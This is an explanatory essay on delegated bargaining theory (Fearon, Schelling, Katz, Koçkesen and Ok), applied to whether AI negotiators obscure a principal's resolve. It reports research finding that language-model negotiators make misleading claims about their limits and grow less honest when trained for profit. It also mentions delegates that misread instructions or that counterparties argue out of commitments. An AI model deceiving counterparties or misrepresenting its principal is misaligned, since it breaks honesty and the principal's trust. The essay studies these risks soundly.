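# Do opaque AI negotiators make a principal's resolve harder to read?

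## What a bargainer does not know about the other side

In delegated bargaining, a person, firm or state (the principal) has someone else (the delegate) negotiate, and sometimes decide, on its behalf. Lawyers, brokers and ambassadors have long done this work, and software built on large language models (AI systems that can converse in ordinary text) can now do it too. People disagree about how an AI delegate affects the counterparty, the side that faces it. Some expect the principal to become easier to read, because the AI follows its instructions and carries out its threats, which leaves no room for bluffing. Others think the counterparty may know less about the principal than it would when facing a human delegate, because it usually cannot inspect the model, its instructions or the principal's power to overrule the model.

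Both positions concern how much one bargainer can learn about another's limits, which is a problem whether or not a machine is negotiating. Suppose a farm and a restaurant group are negotiating a season's supply of vegetables. A contract would leave them $100,000 better off in total, and they have to agree on how to split it. The farm owner's walk-away value is what she would earn by selling elsewhere, and it is the least she should accept from the restaurants. She knows this figure and they don't. She is bluffing if she claims a limit she would not stand by, for example by saying she will sell to a waiting supermarket rather than take less than half of the $100,000, when there is no supermarket.

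The restaurants most want to know the farmer's resolve, meaning how much of the cost of no agreement she would bear rather than concede. Her walk-away value is a large part of that but perhaps not all of it, since two farmers with the same fallback may differ in patience or pride. NSI's *Resolve in International Politics* (2019) summarizes a talk in which the political scientist Joshua Kertzer similarly separates the costs a state faces from fighting or backing down from the state's disposition. He stresses that nobody can observe resolve directly. The restaurants' uncertainty about the farmer's resolve is strategic ambiguity, and it exists whether or not she is trying to create it.

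### Why the two sides cannot simply ask

It is not obvious that ignorance about the other side should prevent a deal. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) considers states, for which failed talks can mean war. War is costly, so both sides would have done better to sign at the start whatever settlement eventually ends it. He imagines two parties dividing $100, either of whom can force a fight. Fighting costs each of them $20, and each has an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is therefore worth $30 to each side, and both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. The puzzle is why rational parties would ever fail to agree on one.

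Fearon's general version sets the prize at 1. State A wins a war with probability p, and the two sides' costs of fighting are c_A and c_B. Any settlement that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B is better than war for both. If A knew c_B, it would demand the most B would accept, p + c_B, and there would be no war. When A does not know c_B, raising its demand x slightly gains a little more from every possible opponent who would still give way, but provokes some others to fight. Against each of those, A loses the difference between x and its war payoff, x − p + c_A. A's best demand balances the two effects. Fearon proves that, under broad conditions, this demand always carries some chance of war when A's own war costs are small enough, even if the two states agree completely about who is stronger.

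In Fearon's model, A cannot find out what B would fight over by asking. B can announce anything it likes before A moves, without directly affecting either side's payoff, but A makes the same demand as before and the risk of war is unchanged. If a particular statement led A to soften its demand, every B would make that statement, whether or not it was willing to fight, and A would learn nothing from it. (The proof covers equilibria in which A does not choose its demand at random, and Fearon notes that such talk can matter in other kinds of bargaining.) Explaining the breakdown therefore requires both private information and an incentive to misrepresent it.

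His main example is the weeks before the First World War. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia had reason to talk tough whatever it meant to do. Three days earlier the German foreign secretary, Jagow, had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

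A state may also misrepresent itself as weaker than it is. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan might have won concessions by correcting the Russian view. But Russia had no reason to believe an unsupported claim, and Japan would have made winning harder by explaining how it planned to win.

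Signals reveal resolve better when sending them has consequences that would deter a less resolved party. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public declarations that would hurt a leader politically at home if they proved false. These signals do not remove the danger of war and may increase it, because those that best distinguish resolved parties from others often carry a real risk of war. Fearon also explains that rational states can go to war even when everyone's resolve is known, because neither side can trust the other to keep the bargain later.

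### The base game

Suppose the restaurant group (the proposer) and the farm (the responder) are dividing 100, in thousands of dollars. The proposer can make a hard demand, 80 for itself and 20 for the farm, or offer an even split. The farm then accepts or leaves. If it leaves, the proposer gets 0 and the farm gets its walk-away value, which is 15 if the farm is "unresolved" and 45 if it is "resolved". The proposer does not know which type the farm is, only the probability q that it is resolved.

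Both kinds of farm accept 50, so the even split gives the proposer 50 for certain. An unresolved farm also accepts 20, since 20 is more than 15, but a resolved farm refuses it. The hard demand is therefore worth 80(1 − q) on average, and it pays when

80(1 − q) > 50, that is, when q < 0.375.

Below that threshold a rational proposer makes the hard demand and talks fail with probability q. At q = 0.3 the hard demand is worth 56, six more than the even split, and three negotiations in ten collapse. Each collapse is a pure waste. A resolved farm goes home with 45 and the restaurants with nothing, when both would have preferred 50 each. (A proposer free to name any figure would shade its offers to just above 15 or 45. The threshold would then move to about 0.35, and the reasoning would be the same.)

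Which negotiations collapse is a matter of luck, because the proposer does the same thing every time and sometimes meets a resolved farm. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues more generally that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining an individual war is like explaining why a coin landed heads. The objection is fair, but it limits the theory's ability to explain single cases more than its ability to explain rates. A change that cuts the failure rate from 30 per cent to zero is worth understanding even if nobody can identify the deals it saved.

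### What a claim is worth

Now let the farm speak first. It can say "I will not take less than 50", or say nothing. Keep q at 0.3. Resolved farms always make the claim, and unresolved farms make it at some rate b, the bluffing rate. By Bayes' rule, a proposer who hears the claim should put the probability that the farm is resolved at

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7b).

If b = 0, unresolved farms never bluff, so the claim proves that a farm is resolved. The proposer offers 50 to farms that make the claim and demands 80 from those that don't, and all of them accept.

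If b = 0.5, the probability after the claim is 0.46, which is above 0.375, so the proposer still offers the even split. No talks fail, and the bluffers get 50 instead of the 20 they would have got by admitting the truth.

If b = 1, everyone makes the claim, so it carries no information. The proposer therefore keeps its prior probability of 0.3, makes the hard demand, and loses the deal 30 per cent of the time.

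| Bluffing rate b | Probability of resolve after the claim | Proposer's average gain | Resolved farm gets | Unresolved farm gets | Talks that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 71 | 50 | 20 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 60.5 | 50 | 50 if it bluffs, 20 if silent | 0% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 56 | 45 | 20 | 30% |

In the middle row, some ambiguity remains and every negotiation still succeeds, but the proposer gives bluffers more than it needs to. Ambiguity can therefore remain without causing negotiations to break down, and a principal with a poor fallback may have good reason to want to preserve it.

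That row is also unstable. An unresolved farm that stays silent gives up 30, and nothing within the game punishes a lie, so more farms should start to bluff. Once b passes about 0.71, the probability after the claim drops below 0.375 and the proposer stops giving way. From there up to b = 1, the claim still shifts the proposer's belief a little but no longer changes the demand, which is also what Fearon found for costless announcements. Something outside the game has to keep the bluffing rate lower, such as a reputation the farmer needs next season, a dislike of lying, or a contract that penalises false statements. The delegate she sends might also keep it lower.

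### The delegate's conduct and the principal's resolve

Suppose the farmer has an AI system negotiate for her, with orders to refuse anything under 50. The restaurants are now unsure whether the system will in fact turn down an offer of 20. They are also unsure what the farmer would do if the system failed to get its price, or if she were free to overrule it. If her fallback is 15, she would like to step in and take the 20, but if it is 45, she would not. Arguments about AI negotiators often confuse uncertainty about the system with uncertainty about the farmer.

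A bargainer can be certain about the delegate and still not know the principal's resolve. Suppose the restaurants have seen the order and know that the software will follow it. If the farmer cannot intervene, the hard demand always fails, so they offer 50 whatever they believe about q. They never find out whether she had another buyer, and for this one deal they do not need to. Thomas Schelling's work in the 1950s on bargaining through agents with rigid instructions rests on this possibility. If she can intervene, her resolve matters again. Let v be the chance that an unresolved farmer steps in and accepts 20. At q = 0.3, the hard demand is then worth 80 × 0.7 × v, or 56v, which beats 50 only when v is above about 0.89. As long as the restaurants are sure about the machine, a fairly small doubt about whether she would overrule it protects her.

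An AI delegate's behaviour will often be an unreliable guide to its principal's strategy or resolve. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for firms whose AI agents deal with other organisations' agents, describes a "specification-execution gap", in which a principal may have committed to fair dealing but the agent's interpretation at the time decides whether the commitment holds. A false claim from such a delegate may therefore reflect the principal's strategy or only how the software interpreted its instructions. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that bargain for individual users, concludes that an agreement does not certify that the agent represented its principal faithfully. A delegate that accepts a poor offer may have had a principal with little resolve, or may have represented a determined one badly.

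### Will a machine end the bluffing?

In terms of the base game, those who expect AI delegates to end ambiguity think software will push b towards 0 or make refusal automatic so that the principal's private feelings no longer affect it. There is a serious technical case for this view. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) discusses norms under which machines would identify themselves as machines and commit to avoiding deception. It also describes cryptographic methods that let the owner of information release it for one narrow use and keep the rest private. With such methods, a farmer could in principle prove that her fallback exceeds 40 without showing her books. Somebody could also examine an AI delegate's code and records, which is not possible with a human negotiator's thoughts.

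*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the risks of many AI systems interacting, allows that artificial agents may bring new ways to overcome information gaps as well as new gaps. But it supports the opposing case by tracing bargaining failures to strategic incentives rather than lack of ability, and concludes that more capable AI may not solve them by default. A cleverer delegate working for a farmer with little resolve still gains by claiming that she has a better fallback than she does, and restaurants that cannot see the delegate's instructions have only its claim to go on.

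*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) offers some direct evidence on whether language models bluff. Pairs of models haggled over cheap groceries for up to six rounds. Each model knew its own walk-away price, and in some trials one side also knew the other's. Another model then rated how truthfully the informed side had spoken about its own limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness, with 2 for withholding information without lying. When only one side was informed, all five models averaged between 1.01 and 1.26, roughly the level of claims that are misleading but technically true. When the researchers trained a smaller model to maximise its profit, its honesty fell further, by as much as 0.72 of a point for sellers, although they had never rewarded deception itself.

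So automation alone does not bring b to 0. However, the misleading claims brought no advantage. In every model the uninformed side took more than half of the gains from trade, the opposite of what theory predicts, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues infer that the claims were not credible enough to move the price. The experiment had no human bargainers, and the judge was one of the five models. The experiment is evidence against the idea that machines are honest by nature, but it cannot show whether a counterparty learns less from a machine than from a person.

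### Three possible outcomes

That comparison with a person is what the dispute turns on, and it can come out in three ways.

Ambiguity disappears when the counterparty can tell what will happen if it rejects the delegate's terms. It can tell if the delegate's claims prove resolve, as at b = 0, or if the delegate is certain to refuse and the principal cannot step in.

A delegate leaves ambiguity unchanged if the counterparty learns as much from it as from a human in the same position. The restaurants learn as much from a machine that bluffs half the time as from a human farmer who would do the same. They also learn as much from a machine of unknown type that is equally likely to be scrupulous or a habitual bluffer, because a proposer judging a single claim uses the average rate of bluffing.

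Ambiguity increases when the counterparty learns less. If a delegate expected to bluff nine times in ten replaces the human who bluffs half the time, the probability that a farm claiming to be resolved really is falls from 0.46 to 0.32. The proposer returns to the hard demand, and 30 per cent of talks again fail. The delegate makes resolve more ambiguous overall, even though 0.46 is closer to 0.5 than 0.32 is. With the human, half the unresolved farms keep quiet, which reveals that they are unresolved, so the proposer can tell more farms apart across all those it might meet.

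An AI delegate can make resolve harder to read only to the extent that human negotiators reveal it. If human claims about resolve already carry no information, as in Fearon's model of costless talk, an AI delegate's claims cannot carry less. The worry about opaque delegates therefore assumes that human negotiators do reveal something, whether through reluctance to lie, a reputation at stake or the visible penalty for backing down, and that some of this information is lost when an AI replaces them.

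## 1956 to 1997: Delegates as a way to make threats believable

The strongest case that automated delegates would end bluffing dates from the 1950s, before such delegates existed. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to back down, and that one way to do this is to send an agent with rigid orders. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that he had the idea in graduate school, while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing it in practice.

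### Why it can pay to lose a choice

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) considers deals in which a range of prices would leave both sides better off than no agreement. At any price in that range, at least one side would have conceded more if pressed, and the other side knows it. Each side therefore concedes only when it expects the other not to, so a bargainer who visibly cannot concede has the advantage.

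Schelling's main example is the sale of a house. The buyer values it at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. He could say that $16,000 is his limit, but he would have trouble proving it, because it is false. True claims are easier to prove, for instance by opening audited books. Schelling's solution is for the buyer to make the claim true by placing an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000 the house would then cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him, so the seller can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

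The seller can get around the bet by finding the third party and offering a small sum to release the buyer, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. Schelling concludes that most contractual commitments only move the negotiation to somebody else. They help if that person is hard to reach or has little reason to give way. A delegate has the same problem whenever the counterparty can bypass it and negotiate with the principal.

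### Agents with orders

An agent can commit its principal to a position if its instructions are difficult or impossible to change and the other side can see this. Suppose a board of directors authorises an agent to pay at most $16,000 for the house, and the board cannot legally meet again for several months. If the seller knows all of this, the buyer gets the house at that price, unless the seller has already made a similar commitment to $19,000. A messenger too far away to receive new orders before the deadline serves the same purpose. Schelling also thinks American negotiators hold a firmer position when Congress has fixed their terms by law and plainly will not reconvene in time to change them.

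An agent can also help because it has interests of its own. When a claim is being settled out of court, an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than the driver it insures, because the company has a reputation to protect in later accidents. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives a simple example. A proposer offers a responder either $1 or $5 out of $6 and keeps the rest, but both get nothing if the responder refuses. The responder would take $1 over nothing, so the proposer offers $1. Now suppose the responder hires an agent who earns a fee only by rejecting $1 or accepting $5. If the proposer can see this contract, it offers $5. The responder comes out ahead as long as the agent costs him less than $4.

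Some of Schelling's examples are mechanical. Trucks carry signs warning that the driver does not control the alarm and lock. Banks put time locks on their vaults. Before speaking to a driver, police officers write the car's licence number on a numbered ticket that they cannot erase. Each device or procedure takes away someone's power to give in, so there is less point in threatening that person. Software with a fixed minimum price would work in much the same way.

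Schelling wanted commitments to leave as little room as possible for judgment, because once a threat has failed, both sides would rather avoid the damage of carrying it out and will use any loophole. In 1950 the American agency in charge of Marshall Plan aid announced that it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to others. But it had not settled the base amounts, which would also depend on judgment, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had rewarded or punished anyone. Schelling wrote that the plan "suffered from implausibility." If a farmer tells her software to bargain hard without losing a good deal, her instruction also depends on judgment, and nobody can check afterwards whether the software followed it.

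### The secret doomsday machine

A commitment has to reach the other side before that side acts. Otherwise, Schelling notes, the bargainer has given up flexibility for nothing.

The best-known illustration is Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), on which Schelling served as an adviser. Its doomsday machine was the idea of the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who, according to Air Force Magazine's *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), imagined a computer that would destroy the earth if anyone attacked the United States, and that nobody could stop. Kahn thought the orthodox view of nuclear war was nuts and meant the machine to dramatise it. In the film the Soviet Union has built such a machine, and Strangelove admires it "because of the automated and irrevocable decision-making process which rules out human meddling." But a rogue American general sends his bombers before the Soviets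 have announced the machine, so it cannot deter the attack, and it still goes off.

In the base game, a farm that commits secretly can end up worse off. Suppose 30 per cent of farms are resolved, and every farm gives its software a fixed, secret order to refuse anything under 50. The restaurants still make the hard demand, since they expect unresolved farms to accept 20. Every negotiation now fails, instead of three in ten, and an unresolved farm gets 15 rather than the 20 it would have accepted without the software. Koçkesen and Ok therefore call observability an apparent precondition for this kind of commitment, though proofs about unseen instructions, the first from 1991, allow some exceptions.

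Governments seem never to have built the machine that Strangelove describes. The usual candidate is the Soviet system Perimeter, or Dead Hand. According to Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, Perimeter would bypass the normal chain of command if signs pointed to an attack and it could not reach the General Staff, but an officer in a bunker would then decide whether to launch. The political scientist Dan Reiter, in the chapter *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls* (2025), concludes that no state has given a computer the power to carry out a commitment to go to war independently of human decisions.

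### Threats that leave something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) argues that someone making a threat should normally say that they *will* act. If they say only that they *may* act, they admit that they still have a choice, and the other side can then guess that they will prefer not to hurt themselves when the time comes. But Schelling also describes threats that work because nobody is sure what will happen.

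Two people are in a rowing boat, and one says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both." The other doesn't believe it. But if the first person starts rocking the boat, it might tip over even if neither of them wants it to, so the second person has a reason to row.

Schelling's purest version is a black box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, and if the wrong number comes up, the box starts a total war. Its owner tells the Soviet Union the exact odds and demonstrates that nothing will stop the box until the Soviets meet his demands. The Soviets only have to see that the risk grows while they delay, even if they doubt that he would ever choose war. At 1 per cent a week, for example, the chance of war reaches about 10 per cent after ten weeks and 41 per cent after a year.

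Threatening a small risk of disaster, rather than a certain one, also gives the other side time to comply and makes mistakes less harmful. If a government threatens certain war and the enemy cannot or will not stop, the government must either fight or lose its credibility. If it threatens a one-in-twenty chance of war, it can carry out the threat and probably survive. Schelling adds that an automatic mechanism may be safer, because the enemy has less reason to hold out hoping its owner will back down.

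By the same reasoning, a delegate that might walk away can protect the farmer nearly as well as one that certainly would. Suppose a low offer has some chance r of ending the talks for good, even when the farmer would gladly have accepted it. The arithmetic is the same as for a farmer who might overrule her software. If 30 per cent of farms are resolved, the restaurants should split evenly once r exceeds about 0.11. Even if they were certain the farmer was unresolved, they should split evenly once r exceeded 0.375.

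Schelling says that it can make sense to keep an enemy guessing about anything except one's own motivation, so ambiguity is not always a failure of communication. Doubts about whether the software will break off talks can put pressure on the restaurants, while doubts about the farmer's courage may not. The black box has published odds, but with an opaque delegate the restaurants have to estimate r themselves. If they guess zero, they will make the hard demand and sometimes lose the deal.

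Schelling developed these ideas further in *Arms and Influence* (1966), and historians have since disputed his account of the Cold War. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006), a critique of his work on bargaining, argues that he misrepresented what happened over Cuba and Vietnam. Reiter (2025), in the *Introduction* to the same book on tied hands, claims that since 1945 no state has deliberately created a risk of accidental war to coerce another. If he is right, governments are reluctant to use such threats, but this does not refute the logic of the black box, which nobody has built.

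### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon (1997) sorts costly signals into two types in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. A leader *ties hands* by creating a penalty for backing down later, for example by making a public threat that voters would punish her for abandoning. A leader *sinks costs* by spending money now, for example to mobilise troops. That money is gone whether or not she backs down, so spending it does not make backing down less attractive.

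Fearon modelled each type as a game and looked for its equilibria, where neither side could gain by changing its own strategy. He found that in these equilibria leaders never bluff with either type of signal, meaning they never send a signal and then fail to respond to a challenge. This left him with a puzzle, because real leaders do sometimes bluff. He also found that leaders do better on average by tying hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war.

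The base game shows why tied hands leave no room for bluffing. An unresolved farmer with a fallback of 15 gains only 5 by accepting an offer of 20. Suppose she publicly pledges to refuse less than 50, with a known penalty for breaking the pledge. If the penalty is below 5, she would still take the 20, and the restaurants can ignore the pledge. If it is above 5, she really would refuse, so the pledge is true. (If the restaurants could offer any amount, the penalty would have to be at least 35 for the pledge to hold.) A delegate that cannot accept less than 50 has the same effect as a very large penalty, and the restaurants still learn nothing from it about the farmer's fallback.

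Sinking costs would work badly here. Being believed raises an unresolved farmer's income from 20 to 50 and a resolved one's only from 45 to 50, so the unresolved farmer, whose fallback is weaker, would pay more for the signal. Money spent in advance can distinguish the resolved only when they also have more to gain from being believed. That could be true of a state that cares unusually strongly about a territory and is therefore readier to fight for it.

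The extra danger of tied hands is that the farmer cannot retreat. Suppose the restaurants turn out to have another supplier and will not accept less than 60 of the 100. If she were free to retreat, she could still get up to 40, but if her delegate cannot go below 50, she loses the contract and gets 15.

Fearon's result about bluffing also depends on keeping the two types of signal separate. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising an army combines the two, because it costs money whatever happens and makes fighting more attractive by improving the chance of winning. In his model of such moves, bluffing can occur in equilibrium. An AI delegate could also be a mixed signal if it was expensive to set up and found its principal better alternatives to the deal.

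Reiter goes further, arguing that states mostly avoid tying their hands because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. He finds that every alliance signed since 1945 contains language flexible enough to let members stay out of a fight, and he thinks leaders would rather sink costs. But his explanation depends on how terrible the wrong war would be, and he does not extend the claim to other areas. A firm that risks losing one vegetable contract has much less reason to insist on a way out, so I expect rigid delegates to appear in commerce well before nuclear strategy.

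### When both sides commit

If one side can bind itself, the other usually can too. Schelling imagines a culture in which "cross my heart" makes any offer final. Whoever says it first wins, provided the other hears it in time. If a buyer and seller bargain by letter, each may sign a final offer before the other's arrives. Neither can then retreat, so the sale fails even though both wanted it.

*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) traces the formal work on this problem from Crawford's 1982 model to Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 model. In this literature, an attempt to commit may succeed only with some probability.

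Two sides divide 100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. Each can try to commit to a demand of 80, without knowing whether the other is trying, and each attempt holds with probability s. If only one commitment holds, the side that made it gets 80 and the other gets 20. If neither holds, they split evenly. If both hold, there is no deal.

A side always does better by trying to commit if the other side holds back. If the other side also tries, trying is worth 50(1 − s²) and holding back is worth 50 − 30s. Trying is better when s is below 0.6, so both sides try and the talks fail with probability s². Above 0.6, each side would rather hold back if it knew that the other was trying. If they cannot tell who will hold back, and both follow the same strategy, each has to choose at random between trying and holding back.

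| Chance that an attempt holds | How often each side tries | Talks that fail | Average gain for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | always | 6% | 46.9 |
| 0.5 | always | 25% | 37.5 |
| 0.6 | always | 36% | 32 |
| 0.9 | two times in three | 36% | 32 |
| 1 | three times in five | 36% | 32 |

Each side would have received 50 if neither had been able to commit. Making commitments more reliable worsens the outcome at first and then has no further effect, because each side makes fewer attempts to commit as the danger grows. Perfectly obedient software would therefore not solve the problem. The two sides need to know who committed first, or agree on what a reasonable commitment is.

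People may be better at the latter than theory suggests. Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs of people divide 12 euros. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version only the responder could commit in advance to a minimum, and in another both could commit simultaneously. Commitments were binding, and both players saw them before the proposer made an offer. A selfish responder should have demanded 10 euros. Most responders asked for about half, and when both sides could commit, both sides' demands clustered around an even split. In the later rounds almost no money went to waste, whereas ordinary take-it-or-leave-it offers still led to costly rejections.

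These players knew the exact amount to be divided and what each would lose if they failed to agree. When the two sides' fallbacks are private, as on the farm, an even split may not be acceptable to both, and a reasonable commitment is harder to identify. Still, the experiment is evidence that binding commitments need not cause deadlock when people share an idea of what is fair.

### What "no more bluffing" takes for granted

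A delegate can help its principal without being certain to refuse, as the figures of 0.11 and 0.375 show. The stronger claim that AI delegates will *end* bluffing holds only if the counterparty can treat the delegate's stated limit as a fact, which requires four things to be true.

1. The instructions are fixed. If the farmer can rewrite them or overrule the software, the restaurants can reject its terms and wait for her to step in.

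2. The counterparty sees the instructions before it acts. A hidden limit leaves the restaurants making the same demand as before, with more failed deals as the result.

3. The counterparty believes what it sees. A farmer with no other buyer would be glad to show the restaurants a document ordering her software to refuse less than 50, whether or not the software was really using it. Schelling thought that most available ways of committing were ambiguous or unsure, so seeing one would often not be enough.

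4. The delegate follows the instructions. Strangelove takes the reliability of the Soviet computers for granted, but the Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* warns that attackers can turn such computers into "spies or saboteurs." A counterparty may not even need to break in. Schelling describes how a bargainer can release an opponent from a commitment by persuading him that it does not apply, or that a concession would be consistent with it. A bank's time lock cannot follow such an argument, but a delegate that negotiates in ordinary language might act on it.

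## From 1991: What a commitment is worth when nobody can see the instructions

Most delegates bargain under orders that the other side never sees. A lawyer doesn't show her client's instructions to the opposing lawyer, and a firm has little reason to publish what it has told its software. But Koçkesen and Ok observe that in almost every application of the theory of delegated bargaining, economists had assumed that outsiders could read the contract. In 1991, economists began to work out what happens when outsiders can't.

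### Why a secret order changes nothing

In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) argues that, under conditions discussed below, a contract that outsiders cannot see cannot commit a principal, because the possible Nash equilibrium outcomes are the same with delegates as without them.

The farm and the restaurants show why. In the first case, everyone knows that the farm's fallback is 15, so there is nothing to learn about its resolve. If the restaurants could see that the farm's software must refuse anything below 50, they would offer 50. When they cannot see that instruction, the reasoning is as follows.

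1. The restaurants choose their demand according to what they *expect* the order to be. The actual order cannot influence them.

2. The farmer therefore writes her order taking their demand as given. She can change it in secret at no cost, and the change cannot make the restaurants any tougher.

3. If they are going to offer 20, she does better with an order to accept, which brings her 20, than with an order to refuse, which leaves her with 15.

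4. The restaurants can work this out too, so they expect an order to accept 20, and they demand 80.

She gets 20, the same as if she had negotiated in person. If a farmer secretly orders her software to refuse anything under 50 and then loses the deal, she has made a mistake, because she would have gained by quietly changing the order.

Suppose the fallback is private again and 30 per cent of farmers are resolved. Resolved farmers tell their software to refuse 20, and unresolved farmers tell it to accept. The restaurants cannot see the instructions, but they know which instructions suit each kind of farmer, so they put the chance of a refusal at 0.3, as they would if they were bargaining with the farmer directly. They make the hard demand, and 30 per cent of talks fail. Hidden instructions therefore bring back the ambiguity of direct bargaining but do not by themselves add to it.

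This is a problem for both sides of the dispute about AI delegates. Even if the software obeys its instructions, a counterparty who can't see them still has to guess the principal's resolve. But people who think an opaque delegate makes resolve *harder* to read need a reason besides its secret instructions, such as a delegate that misreads them, a counterparty that misjudges what a sensible principal would have ordered, or the loss of whatever a human negotiator would reveal.

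### When the counterparty can guess the contract

Katz's result depends on two conditions. Both sides must know, and know that the other knows, that some contract "solves" the usual problems of employing an agent, such as getting him to work hard. The principal and the agent must also have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expects these conditions usually won't hold. When they don't, terms the principal wrote only to motivate the agent or share risk with him may also serve as commitments in dealings with outsiders.

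For example, a farmer who cannot tell whether her broker is working may have to pay him by results. Suppose he earns a commission on whatever he brings in above 40. Restaurants that have never seen the agreement, but know how farmers usually pay brokers, can work out that a deal at 20 earns him nothing, so they have a reason to offer more. The farmer could secretly switch him to a flat fee, but then he might stop trying. The second step of the argument above no longer holds, because she now loses something by changing the order.

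An AI delegate may not fit Katz's conditions, even though software needs no commission, because it may have tendencies that its principal did not choose and cannot easily remove. If a developer trains a model to hold out for good prices, restaurants that have negotiated with the same model in other deals may know roughly what it will refuse without seeing this farmer's instructions, but they would be learning about the model rather than about her.

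### A threat that nobody tests

Katz compares Nash equilibria. When everyone knows that the farm is unresolved, there are two. In one, the restaurants offer 20 and the farm accepts. In the other, the farm is set to refuse 20, so the restaurants offer 50 and the farm never has to refuse. When the farmer bargains in person, theorists usually dismiss the second equilibrium, because she would not really refuse 20 if the restaurants offered it. This objection is weaker when she has a delegate. An agent who earns his fee by refusing 20 really would refuse it, and since the restaurants offer 50, she never loses a deal because of his stubbornness.

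Koçkesen and Ok develop this point with the $6 game described earlier. The responder can hire an agent on a tough or a weak contract. The tough one pays him for refusing $1 or accepting $5, and the weak one pays him for accepting either offer. The proposer sees that there is an agent but not which contract the agent has, and should offer $5 if he thinks the chance of a tough contract is above 80 per cent. In one kind of equilibrium the responder hires nobody, because the proposer would be too likely to suspect a weak contract. In the other she hires an agent, usually or always on the tough contract, and gets the $5.

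Koçkesen and Ok think the second kind is more reasonable, because hiring costs money. An agent on a weak contract would bring the responder the same $1 she could have had without him, so she would have no reason to pay for one. A proposer who meets an agent should therefore conclude that the contract is tough. Koçkesen and Ok prove a version of this for a large class of games in which one side can delegate, provided that the agent is cheap enough and nobody renegotiates the contract after play begins. They concede that the proposer might instead think the responder hired the agent by mistake, but they find this unlikely because hiring somebody takes time and thought.

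This argument may not apply well to software. Suppose a negotiating program costs the farmer 2. If she ordered it to accept 20, she would be left with 18, which is less than she could get by herself, so the restaurants can infer that she has given it a firmer order. But if the program also saves her time worth 3, the order to accept 20 leaves her with 21, and she has a good reason to use the program without being tough. The more convenient AI delegates become, the less a counterparty can infer from someone's decision to use one.

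Secret delegation can also make behaviour harder to predict. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008), in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, describe later proofs that unseen delegates can support any Nash equilibrium outcome in which the principals get more than they could guarantee themselves. When restaurants face an unresolved farmer in person, the only sensible prediction is that she will take the 20. If she sends a delegate, there are at least two sensible predictions, and the restaurants can't work out from the rules of the game which is right. They already know her resolve, so their uncertainty is about the delegate's conduct, but this is still an exception to the claim that secrecy adds nothing.

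### Changing the order after the offer

So far, the farmer has not changed her order after the restaurants make their offer. But if they offer 20 and her contract tells her agent to refuse, she and the agent can both gain by replacing it. She would get 20 instead of 15, and they could share the difference. The restaurants can foresee this. Gerratana and Koçkesen explain that in ultimatum bargaining, if the contract can cover every contingency and the two can freely rewrite it, the only equilibrium outcome is the one that would occur without a delegate, even if outsiders can see the original contract.

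They also give an exception, in which the principal cannot see what the other side offered. A proposer can offer 1 or 2 out of 3, and both sides get nothing if there is no deal. The responder's agent keeps whatever he wins but owes his principal 2 if he makes a deal and 0.5 if he doesn't. If offered 2, he accepts and breaks even. If offered 1, he would lose 1 by accepting but only 0.5 by refusing, so he refuses.

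After an offer of 1, the agent would like to tell his principal what happened and ask to pay her less than 2. But an agent who had been offered 2 would have the same reason to claim that he was offered 1, so she turns him down. The contract stands, and the proposer offers 2. The principal's ignorance of the offer protects the commitment here, but Gerratana and Koçkesen show that it does not in a very similar game, where the agent can offer her a new payment that she prefers whatever the other side has done.

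An AI delegate will often lack this protection. If the farmer can open a log and see an offer of 20, she can change the order without relying on anyone's report of the offer. Keeping the principal well informed therefore weakens the commitment, though it is normally a good quality in a delegate.

### Evidence that is slightly wrong, or only sometimes there

A counterparty may have some evidence about the delegate's orders without seeing them clearly. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, cites Kyle Bagwell's well-known 1995 result that even slight noise in what the second mover observes can destroy the value of the first mover's commitment.

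The farm example shows how this can happen. As before, everyone knows that the farm is unresolved. The farmer can pay 1 to set up a firm order, which rejects any offer below 50, or set up a flexible one for free. The restaurants receive a report of her choice that is right 99 times in 100.

In equilibrium, the farmer cannot be certain to choose the firm order. If she were, the restaurants would treat any report of a flexible order as one of the rare errors and offer 50 regardless, so she could save 1 by choosing the flexible order. She can, however, be certain to choose the flexible order. The restaurants then treat any report of firmness as an error and demand 80, so she gains nothing by paying for a firm order. The same argument holds even if the report is wrong only once in a million.

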